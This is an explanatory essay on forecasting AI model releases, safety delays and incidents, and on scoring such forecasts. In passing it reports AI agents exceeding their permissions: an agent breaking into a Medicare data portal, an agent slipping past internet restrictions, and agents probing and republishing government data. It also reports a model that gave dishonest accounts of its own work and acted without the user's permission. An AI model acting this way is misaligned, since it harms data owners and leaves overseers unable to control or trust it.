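# Forecasting safety incidents, model releases and delays at AI developers

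## What is being forecast, and what counts as a warning

Outsiders try to predict three kinds of event at companies that build large AI models: the release of a new model, a decision to delay or withhold one, and an accident or breach in which an AI system does something it should not have done. The companies are mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and sometimes Google and Meta. Some forecasters bet money on exchanges. Others post probabilities on forecasting websites, fit statistical models to databases of past accidents, or watch cloud providers' catalogues for unannounced models.

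### Three kinds of event

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with unusually strict limits on what users could do with it, as *Behold Mythos!* reported, while the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 went only to organisations that Anthropic had approved. Earlier that month, people had spotted an entry for "claude-fable-5" in listings for Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the background notes of a forecasting question that Mantic reproduces. Such an entry is a leading indicator, something that can be observed before an event and changes the probability of that event.

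The second kind of event is a delay. The delays that matter most here are safety holds, in which a developer delays or restricts a model because of a risk it found. OpenAI announced one on 28 September 2026 for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

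An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits with a real chance of harm. For example, early on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not notice the message until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public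 on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and that Albanese said investigators would examine that failure.

Forecasting a release is very different from forecasting an incident. A developer chooses its release date, and some of its employees know the date before the public does, so predicting a release partly means finding out what somebody already knows. Nobody had scheduled the Medicare breach. On 18 June, the most anyone could have offered was a rate (so many breaches of this sort per year) and perhaps some sign that the rate was rising. It's also hard to learn from incident forecasts, because it can take months to find out whether they were right. Somebody who had predicted that an AI agent would break into a government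 website in June 2026 would have seemed wrong until the end of September.

Safety holds fall between the two, because the developer makes the decision but in response to test results it can't fully foresee. A delay can also only be measured against a schedule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the release date of an earlier model, Astra, was already unclear when OpenAI slowed work on it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited a recent security incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rules. Those reasons justify a hold, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how many weeks it added. GPT-6.1 Astra did have a target, an October launch, but Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was "delaying"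 the model and Mint wrote that it was "scrapping" it. A forecast that the model would not be out by 31 October has the same outcome under either description, but the outcome of a forecast that OpenAI would cancel it depends on which description is right.

### How a question becomes a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on yes-or-no questions. A contract typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and traders buy from and sell to one another rather than betting against the house, as Adams (2026) explains in *It's Not On The House*. The two largest are Kalshi and Polymarket.

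Suppose a "Yes" share costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance. She expects the share to pay 30 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 10% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and observers read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance.

A contract has two prices, the highest a buyer currently offers (the bid) and the lowest a seller will accept (the ask). The usual convention is to take the midpoint, according to an essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. The price of the latest trade can mislead. On 1 September 2026 a Kalshi contract on a public release of Anthropic's Mythos before the new year last traded at 25 cents, but that trade covered only 38 contracts, and the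 bid and ask were 15 and 24 cents. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, therefore read the market as giving a chance of 15% to 24% rather than "a quarter". Low prices can overstate an event's chance, because a trader who is sure it won't happen must still tie up about 85 cents for months to earn 15, less fees, and many won't bother.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus work without money, and participants compete for good scores instead. Each participant enters a probability and can revise it as news comes in. The platform combines the entries, commonly by taking the median and giving recent forecasts more weight. The median limits the effect of outliers. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 70%, the average is 23% but the median is 12%. The weakness of this method is that someone who knows a great deal has little more influence than someone who knows nothing,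 unless the platform weights people by their record. On an exchange, a confident trader can stake more. On Manifold, where the Claude Fable question appeared, people trade as on an exchange but with play money.

Each of these systems needs a resolution rule, which is a written statement of how to decide whether a question ends Yes or No. The wording of the rule can determine the answer when an event is ambiguous. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders had bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" there. She then appeared briefly in the background of another artist's show, without a microphone.

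The deadline is the main risk in a market's rule for AI incidents, because the market may count only incidents disclosed by then. Such a market forecasts disclosures rather than incidents. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a student who bought contracts that would pay if the company Strategy sold any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold some in the last week of May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket ruled that the disclosure came too late, and the student lost $35,000. Under the same ruling, a contract on "an AI agent breaks into a government website by 30 June" would resolve No for the Medicare breach, because the breach happened on 19 June but wasn't disclosed until after the deadline.

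### When is a model released?

The launch of 9 June 2026 is a good test of what counts as a "release". People had been betting on it since March, when a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic launched a Mythos model that only selected organisations could use and a public model with another name.

Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* preserves the rule Polymarket used in the weeks before the launch, which required general public access and excluded any closed beta. The model also had to be named Claude Mythos or be confirmed as the leaked model by Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting. Mythos 5 did not meet the access requirement. Fable 5 did, but it did not have the required name, which left a dispute over whether it was "the same model" with added safeguards. Shortly after the launch, Polymarket added that any model Anthropic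 officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* describes the anger of traders who had backed other dates and objected that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records that the contract for 9 June resolved Yes.

Kalshi had asked nearly the same question. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) quotes its rule, which required a model named Mythos to be released to the public outside a closed beta, though access through an expensive subscription tier counted. On 3 June, the contract for a release before 1 August stood at 68%. On the day of the launch, it fell 82 percentage points to 7%, according to Octagon AI (2026). It later settled No. The Manifold question used a third definition, under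 which developer access or a listing in a major cloud catalogue was enough.

A forecaster who had foreseen every fact about 9 June would still have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi. A similar split occurred within Kalshi on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Kalshi paid out on its question about the next "Mythos-tier" model, but its question about a public Mythos stayed open. Hari explains that the contract settles on the name and the access, whatever the headline, and that seems right. So when two exchanges show different prices for "the same" release, the first thing to compare is the wording of their contracts.

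### When is it an incident?

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. A new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and Mint's account mentions no harm to anyone. OpenAI still paused training on its most capable models. Whether this counts as an incident depends on which definition is used.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". By that definition, the chatbot query was at most a hazard.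 It is debatable whether even the Medicare breach was an incident, since the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient histories.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers also report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. It criticized the incident databases of the time for covering only tangible harms from deployed systems. Those databases would have excluded the chatbot query for two reasons: it did no tangible harm, and it came from a model that the public could not use. Leaving out undeployed models is a serious gap, because many of the agent incidents that became known in 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

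The terms "incident" and "near miss" overlap. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network and touches nothing has produced both, but a model that stays within its permissions and drafts a wrong dose, which a nurse then catches, has produced only a near miss. The chatbot query clearly broke a limit, so the argument is over how real the chance of harm was. The query looks harmless, but the gap in the restrictions might have let an agent reach something more fragile. Calling it a near miss seems safe, but careful people will differ on whether it was an incident. Agents that searched US government websites the same summer raise the same difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that one of them went beyond its instructions by taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission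 and posting it elsewhere online, but officials said that it had exposed nothing confidential.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make. No fact settles that choice, and it affects every number the system produces. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights so that it could run more safety tests, and OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) files the postponement as an AI hazard. A count of hazards from that source therefore includes some precautions as well as dangers.

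### Base rates and who can see the warning

Counting matters because most forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often this kind of event happened in comparable past periods. Forecasters then use leading indicators to adjust the estimate up or down.

Hari's estimate for a public Mythos before 2027 shows how the method works and how little data it can rest on. Anthropic had launched models of this tier on 9 June and 1 September, twelve weeks apart, so Hari put the chance of another launch within four months at 85%. He then supposed that one launch in four would give the public a model with the Mythos name. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.25 gives about 21%, close to the market price. But neither of the two earlier launches had given the public a model with that name. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the successes and two to the trials, turns that record into (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or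 one in four. The one-in-four figure therefore comes mostly from the formula's starting assumption rather than from Anthropic's behaviour.

The definition of a leading indicator also doesn't specify who observes it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents of the group that in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff on call decided that the test could continue. The alert was a warning to those staff, but outsiders had no access to it.

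### Who wants these forecasts

Businesses that build on one company's model want to know when the next version is coming and whether the current one might become unavailable. A US export-control order, for example, took both of Anthropic's June models offline for nearly three weeks. Investors care because launches and scandals affect revenue. Regulators want time to prepare. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators have often been caught off guard, citing early drafts of the European Union's AI Act that left out general-purpose foundation models. Safety researchers want to know which failures are becoming more common so that they can work on those first.

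The available forecasts may not be useful to any of these people. Asterisk's essay counts dozens of AI markets with $25 million in trading, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date, and finds little in them to help a customer choose a supplier or an official choose a rule. The essay's author has a competing product to sell, but the complaint about the questions is fair. Some officials can also ask the companies directly. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its August slowdown.

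More worrying for forecasting incidents, the essay argues that public markets monitor risks that are already well known and do not detect new ones, because a story must be big before it attracts enough traders. In its example, a thinly traded Kalshi contract on German COVID cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes.

### The kinds of evidence

Case reports, in which journalists and companies reconstruct what people knew before an event, are the richest evidence on whether forecasting works. However, they are written by people who already know the outcome and who seldom count the times when the same signal led to nothing. Market prices avoid this hindsight because they are recorded before the outcome, but they exist only for questions that an exchange chose to list, and the Mythos contracts show how much can depend on the wording of a clause. Statistical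 models can estimate how many incidents to expect in a year. Because they are fitted to databases of published reports, a burst of press attention can look like a burst of accidents. Forecasters can also judge the chances of events that have never happened before, which is why few of their judgements have yet been tested against an outcome. Official incident reports come closest to what happened inside a company, but they tend to come late and consist largely of the developer's own account.

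## How the accuracy of a warning is measured

The simplest way to score these forecasts, counting how often they are right, is misleading for rare events. If a serious AI incident happens in 4 months out of 100, someone who predicts "no incident" every month will be right 96% of the time without ever giving a warning.

Plain accuracy can hide a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events, because it gives as much credit for correctly forecasting that nothing will happen as for correctly forecasting the event. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools Finley's 2,803 forecasts and finds that 96.6% were correct. Within two months of Finley's publication, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley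 had some skill, since he predicted tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A better method starts by sorting the forecasts into four groups. For example, a hypothetical warning signal for AI incidents, such as a burst of user complaints about agents exceeding their permissions, appears in 13 of the 100 months.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
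|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 hits | 10 false alarms | 13 |
| No warning | 1 miss | 86 correct silences | 87 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Recall is the share of incidents that had a warning, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of warnings followed by an incident, here 3 out of 13, or about 23%. The signal is 89% accurate, which is worse than always forecasting "never", but that forecast has a recall of zero.

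Precision is low because there are 24 quiet months for every month with an incident, so even a small error rate in the quiet months produces more false alarms than hits. If incidents were a quarter as common and the signal worked equally well, precision would fall to about 7%.

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, cautions against confusing the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. The rate divides false alarms by quiet months (10 out of 96, about 10%), while the ratio divides them by warnings (10 out of 13, about 77%). A company selling this signal could truthfully advertise a 10% false alarm rate even though more than three in four of its warnings are wrong.

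Many people have tried to reduce the table to one number. Replying to Finley in 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a score equivalent to recall minus the false alarm rate. It gives 0.52 for Finley, 0.65 for the invented signal, and zero for anyone who always or never warns. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) favours Peirce's score for extreme weather because it does not explicitly depend on the base rate. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, points out a weakness. When events are rare, the score approaches recall because the huge number of correct silences makes the false alarm rate tiny.

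Gilbert's alternative leaves the correct silences out. He divided hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives 0.23 for Finley and 0.21 for the signal, and then refined the ratio by subtracting the hits that random guessing would produce. The unrefined ratio, which meteorologists now call the critical success index, tends towards zero as events become more extreme. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), a study of rain and wind forecasts, therefore adds an index by Ferro and Stephenson that stays informative for extremes. With H for recall and F for the false alarm rate, it is

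SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

The invented signal scores 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though most of its warnings are wrong. This is a good reason to publish recall and precision side by side instead of a single index.

Recall and precision are also more practical because they don't use the number of correct silences. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, observes that nobody can count these without first defining a "no warning" case. The 100 months above contain about 3,000 days, so counting days instead of months, with each false alarm as one day, would lower the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.3% without improving the signal.

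Finley predicted tornadoes on nearly twice as many occasions as observers reported them, which Stephenson attributes mostly to the sparse network of observers. Some of his false alarms were probably real tornadoes that nobody recorded. Correct warnings of AI incidents can also be counted as false alarms, since a breach can stay hidden from the public for months, as the Medicare breach did. A precision figure for AI incidents therefore needs a date, and somebody has to recompute it later.

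### Scoring probabilities

Recall and precision can only be calculated for yes-or-no warnings, but most forecasters state probabilities. A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains that judging a system requires a large number of such forecasts.

The most common score is the one that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. Write p for the stated probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N forecasts,

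Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)².

The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = (1/N) × Σ −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome).

The unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. Lower scores are better for both formulas as written here, but some authors drop the minus sign so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature uses both conventions.

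Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an incident in each of five months and a 60% chance in each of another five. No incidents happen in the 10% months, and two happen in the 60% months.

| Forecast | Outcome | Months | Squared gap | Log penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No incident | 5 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 60% | Incident | 2 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 60% | No incident | 3 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
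| Average | | 10 | 0.145 | 0.62 |

Older Brier scores can be twice as large as modern ones. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so its scale runs from 0 to 2.

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.9998), but their log scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite log score. This sensitivity is mostly an advantage for rare incidents, since 1% and 0.01% call for very different preparations, but it also means that one bad forecast can outweigh an otherwise good record. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of the exchange Polymarket, limits the penalty by treating any probability below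 0.5% as 0.5%.

Both scores are proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if no other forecast has an equally good expected score. Brier wanted this property because he had seen forecasters "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of studying the weather.

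Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof for the Brier score. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster scores best by reporting the probability they believe.

The absolute difference between p and x, without squaring, fails this test. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so expects a difference of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0% instead, she expects only 0.30. Her best strategy is therefore to say 0% for every event she considers less likely than not, which is the same problem that plain accuracy has.

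### Skill and calibration

A proper score can still mislead when events are rare. In the 100 months with 4 incidents, a constant forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 0.04, which looks superb next to the 0.145 in the table above. But the months with few incidents were easier to forecast. The usual correction is a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a reference forecast, normally the base rate:

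skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%, the reference has 0, and a forecaster worse than the reference has a negative skill. A constant forecast of 4% scores 0.0384 over the 100 months, so a constant forecast of "never" has a skill of −4%. In the ten-month example, the base rate of 20% scores 0.16, so the forecaster's skill is about 9%.

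The accuracy of forecasts based on the invented warning signal depends heavily on the probabilities its users state. If they treat the signal as certain, saying 100% when it appears and 0% when it doesn't, their Brier score is 0.11 and their skill is −186%. If they say 23% when it appears and 1% when it doesn't, their skill is about 14%, even though the signal's hits and false alarms are the same.

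To see where a score comes from, one can split it into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easy way to do it, by swapping each forecast for the frequency that actually followed it. In the ten months, that turns 10% into 0% and 60% into 40%, and the Brier score improves from 0.145 to 0.120. The difference of 0.025 is the calibration error (Siegert uses the traditional name, reliability). The corrected forecasts also beat the base rate, by 0.160 − 0.120 = 0.040. This part is the resolution, and it measures how well the forecaster separated dangerous months from safe ones. The base rate's own score, 0.160, measures how uncertain the events were to begin with. So

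0.145 = 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.160.

The distinction matters because calibration is easier to correct than resolution. In a set of 85 rain forecasts reported by Brier, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more. A reader who knows this can lower those high probabilities. A forecaster who says 4% every month may be perfectly calibrated, but no adjustment to those forecasts will show which months are riskier.

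Small samples make recalibrated forecasts look better than they are. For example, five months without an event do not justify a forecast of 0%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split, when computed from a sample, overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

Siegert also considers a constant average a poor reference when there is a trend. In his example of forecasts of European summer temperatures, the resolution (on a related score) fell by almost half when he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature. If AI incidents are becoming more common, anyone who has noticed the rise will beat a constant base rate without knowing anything about the next incident. Last year's rate or a fitted trend is a fairer reference, and it should use only data available at the time of the forecast.

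### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning and either the event or its first public report. It matters because a firm that needs a week to prepare for a release has little use for a warning that arrives an hour before. Recall depends heavily on the lead time required. For unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket, Fan and colleagues measured recall of 56% one day before the first public report and 43% a week before it.

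The lead time of a warning about an AI incident can be counted to the incident or to its disclosure, which can be months apart. A warning on 1 August 2026 that an AI agent would turn out to have broken into a government system would have come 54 days before the disclosure of the Medicare breach, but 43 days after the breach itself. An investor worried about a scandal might have found it valuable, but it would have been too late to protect the portal. Studies of incident warnings should report both figures where they can.

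A warning also needs an expiry date. Without one, "An agent will cause a serious breach" will come true eventually, and the longer that takes, the better the warning's lead time will look. With a fixed window, say 30 days, the warning counts as a false alarm if no serious breach happens in that time.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether a precision of 23% is good enough depends on what it costs to respond. Meteorologists use a simple model for this, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event happens. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p, which is an expected loss of pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, or

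p > C / L.

Suppose a software firm is about to spend $30,000 adapting its product to a developer's current model. If a successor comes out within a month, the firm will have to do the work again. Waiting a month would cost it $12,000 in lost sales. The firm should therefore wait if the chance of a release within the month is above a threshold of 12,000/30,000, or 40%. It should go ahead if the market forecast is 25% and wait if it is 55%.

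Precautions against incidents usually have much lower thresholds. Suppose the 100 months above describe break-ins at one agency's data portal, each costing $500,000. Extra monitoring costs $5,000 a month and would halve the damage, saving $250,000 per break-in, so the threshold is 2%. Since the base rate is 4%, an agency with no forecasts should pay for the monitoring every month. Over the 100 months, the monitoring and the remaining damage would cost $1.5 million, compared with $2 million for doing nothing.

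The warning signal lowers the agency's total cost to $1.315 million. An incident follows 23% of warnings but only about 1% of months without a warning, so the agency can monitor only in the 13 months with a warning. Perfect forecasts would lower the cost to $1.02 million, so the signal delivers about 39% of the saving they would, even though ten of its thirteen warnings are false. For an agency with a threshold of exactly 4%, the same as the base rate, the share would be 65%, which is also the signal's Peirce score. Richardson shows that the two are always equal when the threshold equals the base rate.

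Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson cites studies that put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. But the model assumes that every outcome can be given a monetary value and that only the long-run average matters, which is a strange way to treat a disaster that could happen only once. It also assumes that the forecast probabilities are accurate. The forecaster who said 60% when the true frequency was 40% would mislead anyone whose threshold lay between the two.

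People also tire of false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) estimates that the villagers in the fable would lose $60 of work by running to the hillside and $600 of sheep by staying home if a wolf came. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries may be false. But real people stop responding long before false alarms are that common. If compliance falls as the threshold for warning is lowered, the best threshold can be far above C/L. In one version of the paper's model it is about 58%, however little the precaution costs. That version assumes confident forecasts are common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%.

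Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide whether to act. That seems right for AI incidents too, because a hospital and a hedge fund have very different thresholds for acting on a warning. By contrast, a general ended the US Army's tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed predictions would do more harm than the tornadoes, according to *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA.

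### Too few events

The signal's recall of 75% is based on only four incidents, of which it caught three. Had it missed one more, its recall would be 50%. Stephenson recommends adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which lowers the estimate to 4 out of 6, or 67%. The same assumptions give a 95% range for the true recall of roughly 28% to 95%, so the signal might catch nearly all incidents or miss most of them.

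An accuracy score therefore needs error bars at minimum, though some of the standard ones fail here. Stephenson's test compares the odds of a warning before an event with the odds of one before a quiet period. It works well for Finley's forecasts, but it needs more than five cases in every cell of the table, so it doesn't suit the invented signal, which has three hits and one miss.

Probability scores also need large samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to show reliably that a forecaster beats the market's Brier score by 0.02. They assume that Yes and No are equally likely, that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, and that the questions are independent. Incidents at AI developers are often not independent, because one flawed training environment can cause several of them, and ten incidents with the same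 cause may provide little more information than one.

The natural remedy is to collect more cases, by pooling several developers or by counting milder events such as near misses. Rain forecasters face the same choice. Even with a full year of forecasts, *Radar Maxima* had limited evidence for rain above 5 mm an hour and weaker evidence for heavier rain. But a signal that predicts mild events may not predict severe ones. One that predicts agents' small permission errors, for example, could be useless for predicting a break-in. Pooling developers also has a drawback, because a company that publishes its near misses will look more dangerous than one that hides them.

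### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose the developer takes precautions after all 13 of the invented signal's warnings, and the precautions prevent the three incidents. The record then contains no hits, 13 false alarms and one miss, so recall and precision are both zero even though the warnings were useful. A statistical model fitted to that record would give the signal no weight.

Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem. In Richardson's model, a precaution prevents the loss but not the event, so a farmer who covers the crops still finds out whether there was a frost. But if a developer withholds an AI model because it might attack other computers, nobody learns whether it would have.

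When a warning leads to a precaution that prevents the predicted incident, the forecast can still be scored against something the precaution doesn't change. For example, forecasters can predict whether an agent will try to break into an outside system, rather than whether it will succeed, and count blocked attempts in the developer's logs as events. This works when the precaution stops an action at the last moment, but not when the developer cancels the model or changes its training, because then there are no attempts to count.

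Another approach is a conditional forecast, such as "if the developer releases this model without further safeguards, there is a 20% chance of a serious incident within three months". If the developer adds safeguards, the forecast is void and doesn't count as a false alarm. This is fairer to the forecaster, but it excludes the cases in which people took the warning seriously. The remaining cases are probably milder, so the record is still of little use for judging the warnings that mattered most.

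Researchers could in principle respond to a random half of the warnings and compare the outcomes of the two halves. That might be acceptable for an easy precaution against a minor fault, but not for a model that may be dangerous. A forecaster could also keep predictions sealed until the period is over so that they can't influence anyone, but then nobody could use them to prevent harm.

Any forecaster with a poor record can claim that its apparent false alarms were warnings that prevented incidents. Evaluators therefore have to set the rules for crediting a prevented incident beforehand, and they should require independent evidence, such as a log of a blocked attack or a test that reproduces the failure. Some prevented incidents will still leave no evidence, so the measured precision of safety warnings will tend to be too low wherever people act on them.

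### Questions that were already in the news

An accuracy score covers only the questions a forecaster was asked. *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, takes its questions from Polymarket, selecting them by trading volume over the previous 24 hours and trending activity. This gives reliable prices to compare forecasts with, but a good score on such questions doesn't show that the forecaster would have noticed a danger without being asked about it.

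Fan and colleagues dated 208 geopolitical events, but the main contract for 76 of them opened only in the final week before the event. Their recall of 43% a week ahead excludes those 76. Counting them as misses would lower recall to about 27%, which is the more relevant figure for someone who relies on the exchange to learn of trouble.

Selection also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Somebody who answers only easy questions will have a better Brier score than somebody who answers everything, and a score on Metaculus's AI questions can't be compared directly with one on elections. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market price's Brier score on the same questions. This removes much of the advantage of picking easy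 questions, but it can't be applied to questions that no market listed.

For incidents, the better remedy is to set the questions by a rule before anything happens. An organiser might ask every month, for each large developer, whether the company will disclose a breach of an outside system within 90 days. Most of these questions will be intentionally dull, and most answers will be No. The organiser can then list all the incidents that later came to light and count each one without a warning as a miss, even if no question covered it.

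The categories are hard to choose. A narrow question leaves out incidents that nobody has imagined yet. A broad one, such as "any serious AI incident", covers them but leads to disputes over what is serious, and a warning that broad is little help to a security team deciding what to protect.

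## Leaks, public traces and the rhythm of past releases

Releases are easier to forecast than safety incidents or delays because a company has to prepare for them, and any of the preparations can leave a public trace. The company sends the model to cloud partners, updates its apps, drafts an announcement and lets selected customers try the model.

### Where the traces come from

Anthropic sells its models through other companies' clouds as well as directly, and customers there expect a new model on launch day. *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) dates Google's launch of Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026, the same day as Anthropic's own. Google must therefore have set up the model beforehand, including the identifier that programs use to request it. A catalogue entry or an error message can reveal that identifier. Such traces tend to appear shortly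 before launch, and the Azure entry for "claude-fable-5" turned up at most eight days before. A trace doesn't guarantee a launch, because a company can set up a model and then not launch it.

Programmers add support for a model to an app before customers can use it, so app code can contain the names of future models. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a file that let anyone read the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Inside Claude Code* puts the leak at more than 512,000 lines, including references to an unreleased model called Numbat. According to mejba.me, a blog that seems to misspell some of the code names, the code also contained version strings for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out 17 days later, but Anthropic never released Sonnet 4.8. The next Sonnet, three months later, was Sonnet 5. A version string takes almost no effort to add, so it may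 be only a placeholder.

Some developers let the public test a model without revealing who made it, on sites where users compare models or on services that offer many models. On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on one such service, OpenRouter, and people took it for the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A week later Xiaomi's AI team, which a former DeepSeek researcher runs, said that it was an early test build of Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2-Pro, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported. An unnamed model is evidence that some developer has a new system nearly ready, but identifying the developer takes guesswork.

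Draft web pages can appear much earlier. On 26 March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about Claude Mythos had been in a publicly searchable data store, and Anthropic confirmed that early customers were testing the model. Selected organisations got a preview 12 days after the report, and the public got Fable 5 75 days after it. The leaked material was unclear about the name, however. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) describes two versions of the post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. In the Claude Code source, which leaked a few days later, Capybara was a variant of Claude 4.6, so anyone collecting mentions of "Capybara" that week could have mistaken two models for one.

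Executives and spokespeople also reveal plans, usually on purpose. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, its *Release notes* called the model the first in a new family. Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later and Haiku 5.5 nine days after that. Such statements are good evidence of a company's plans but often leave out the date, and even a stated target can slip, as OpenAI's October target for GPT-6.1 Astra did.

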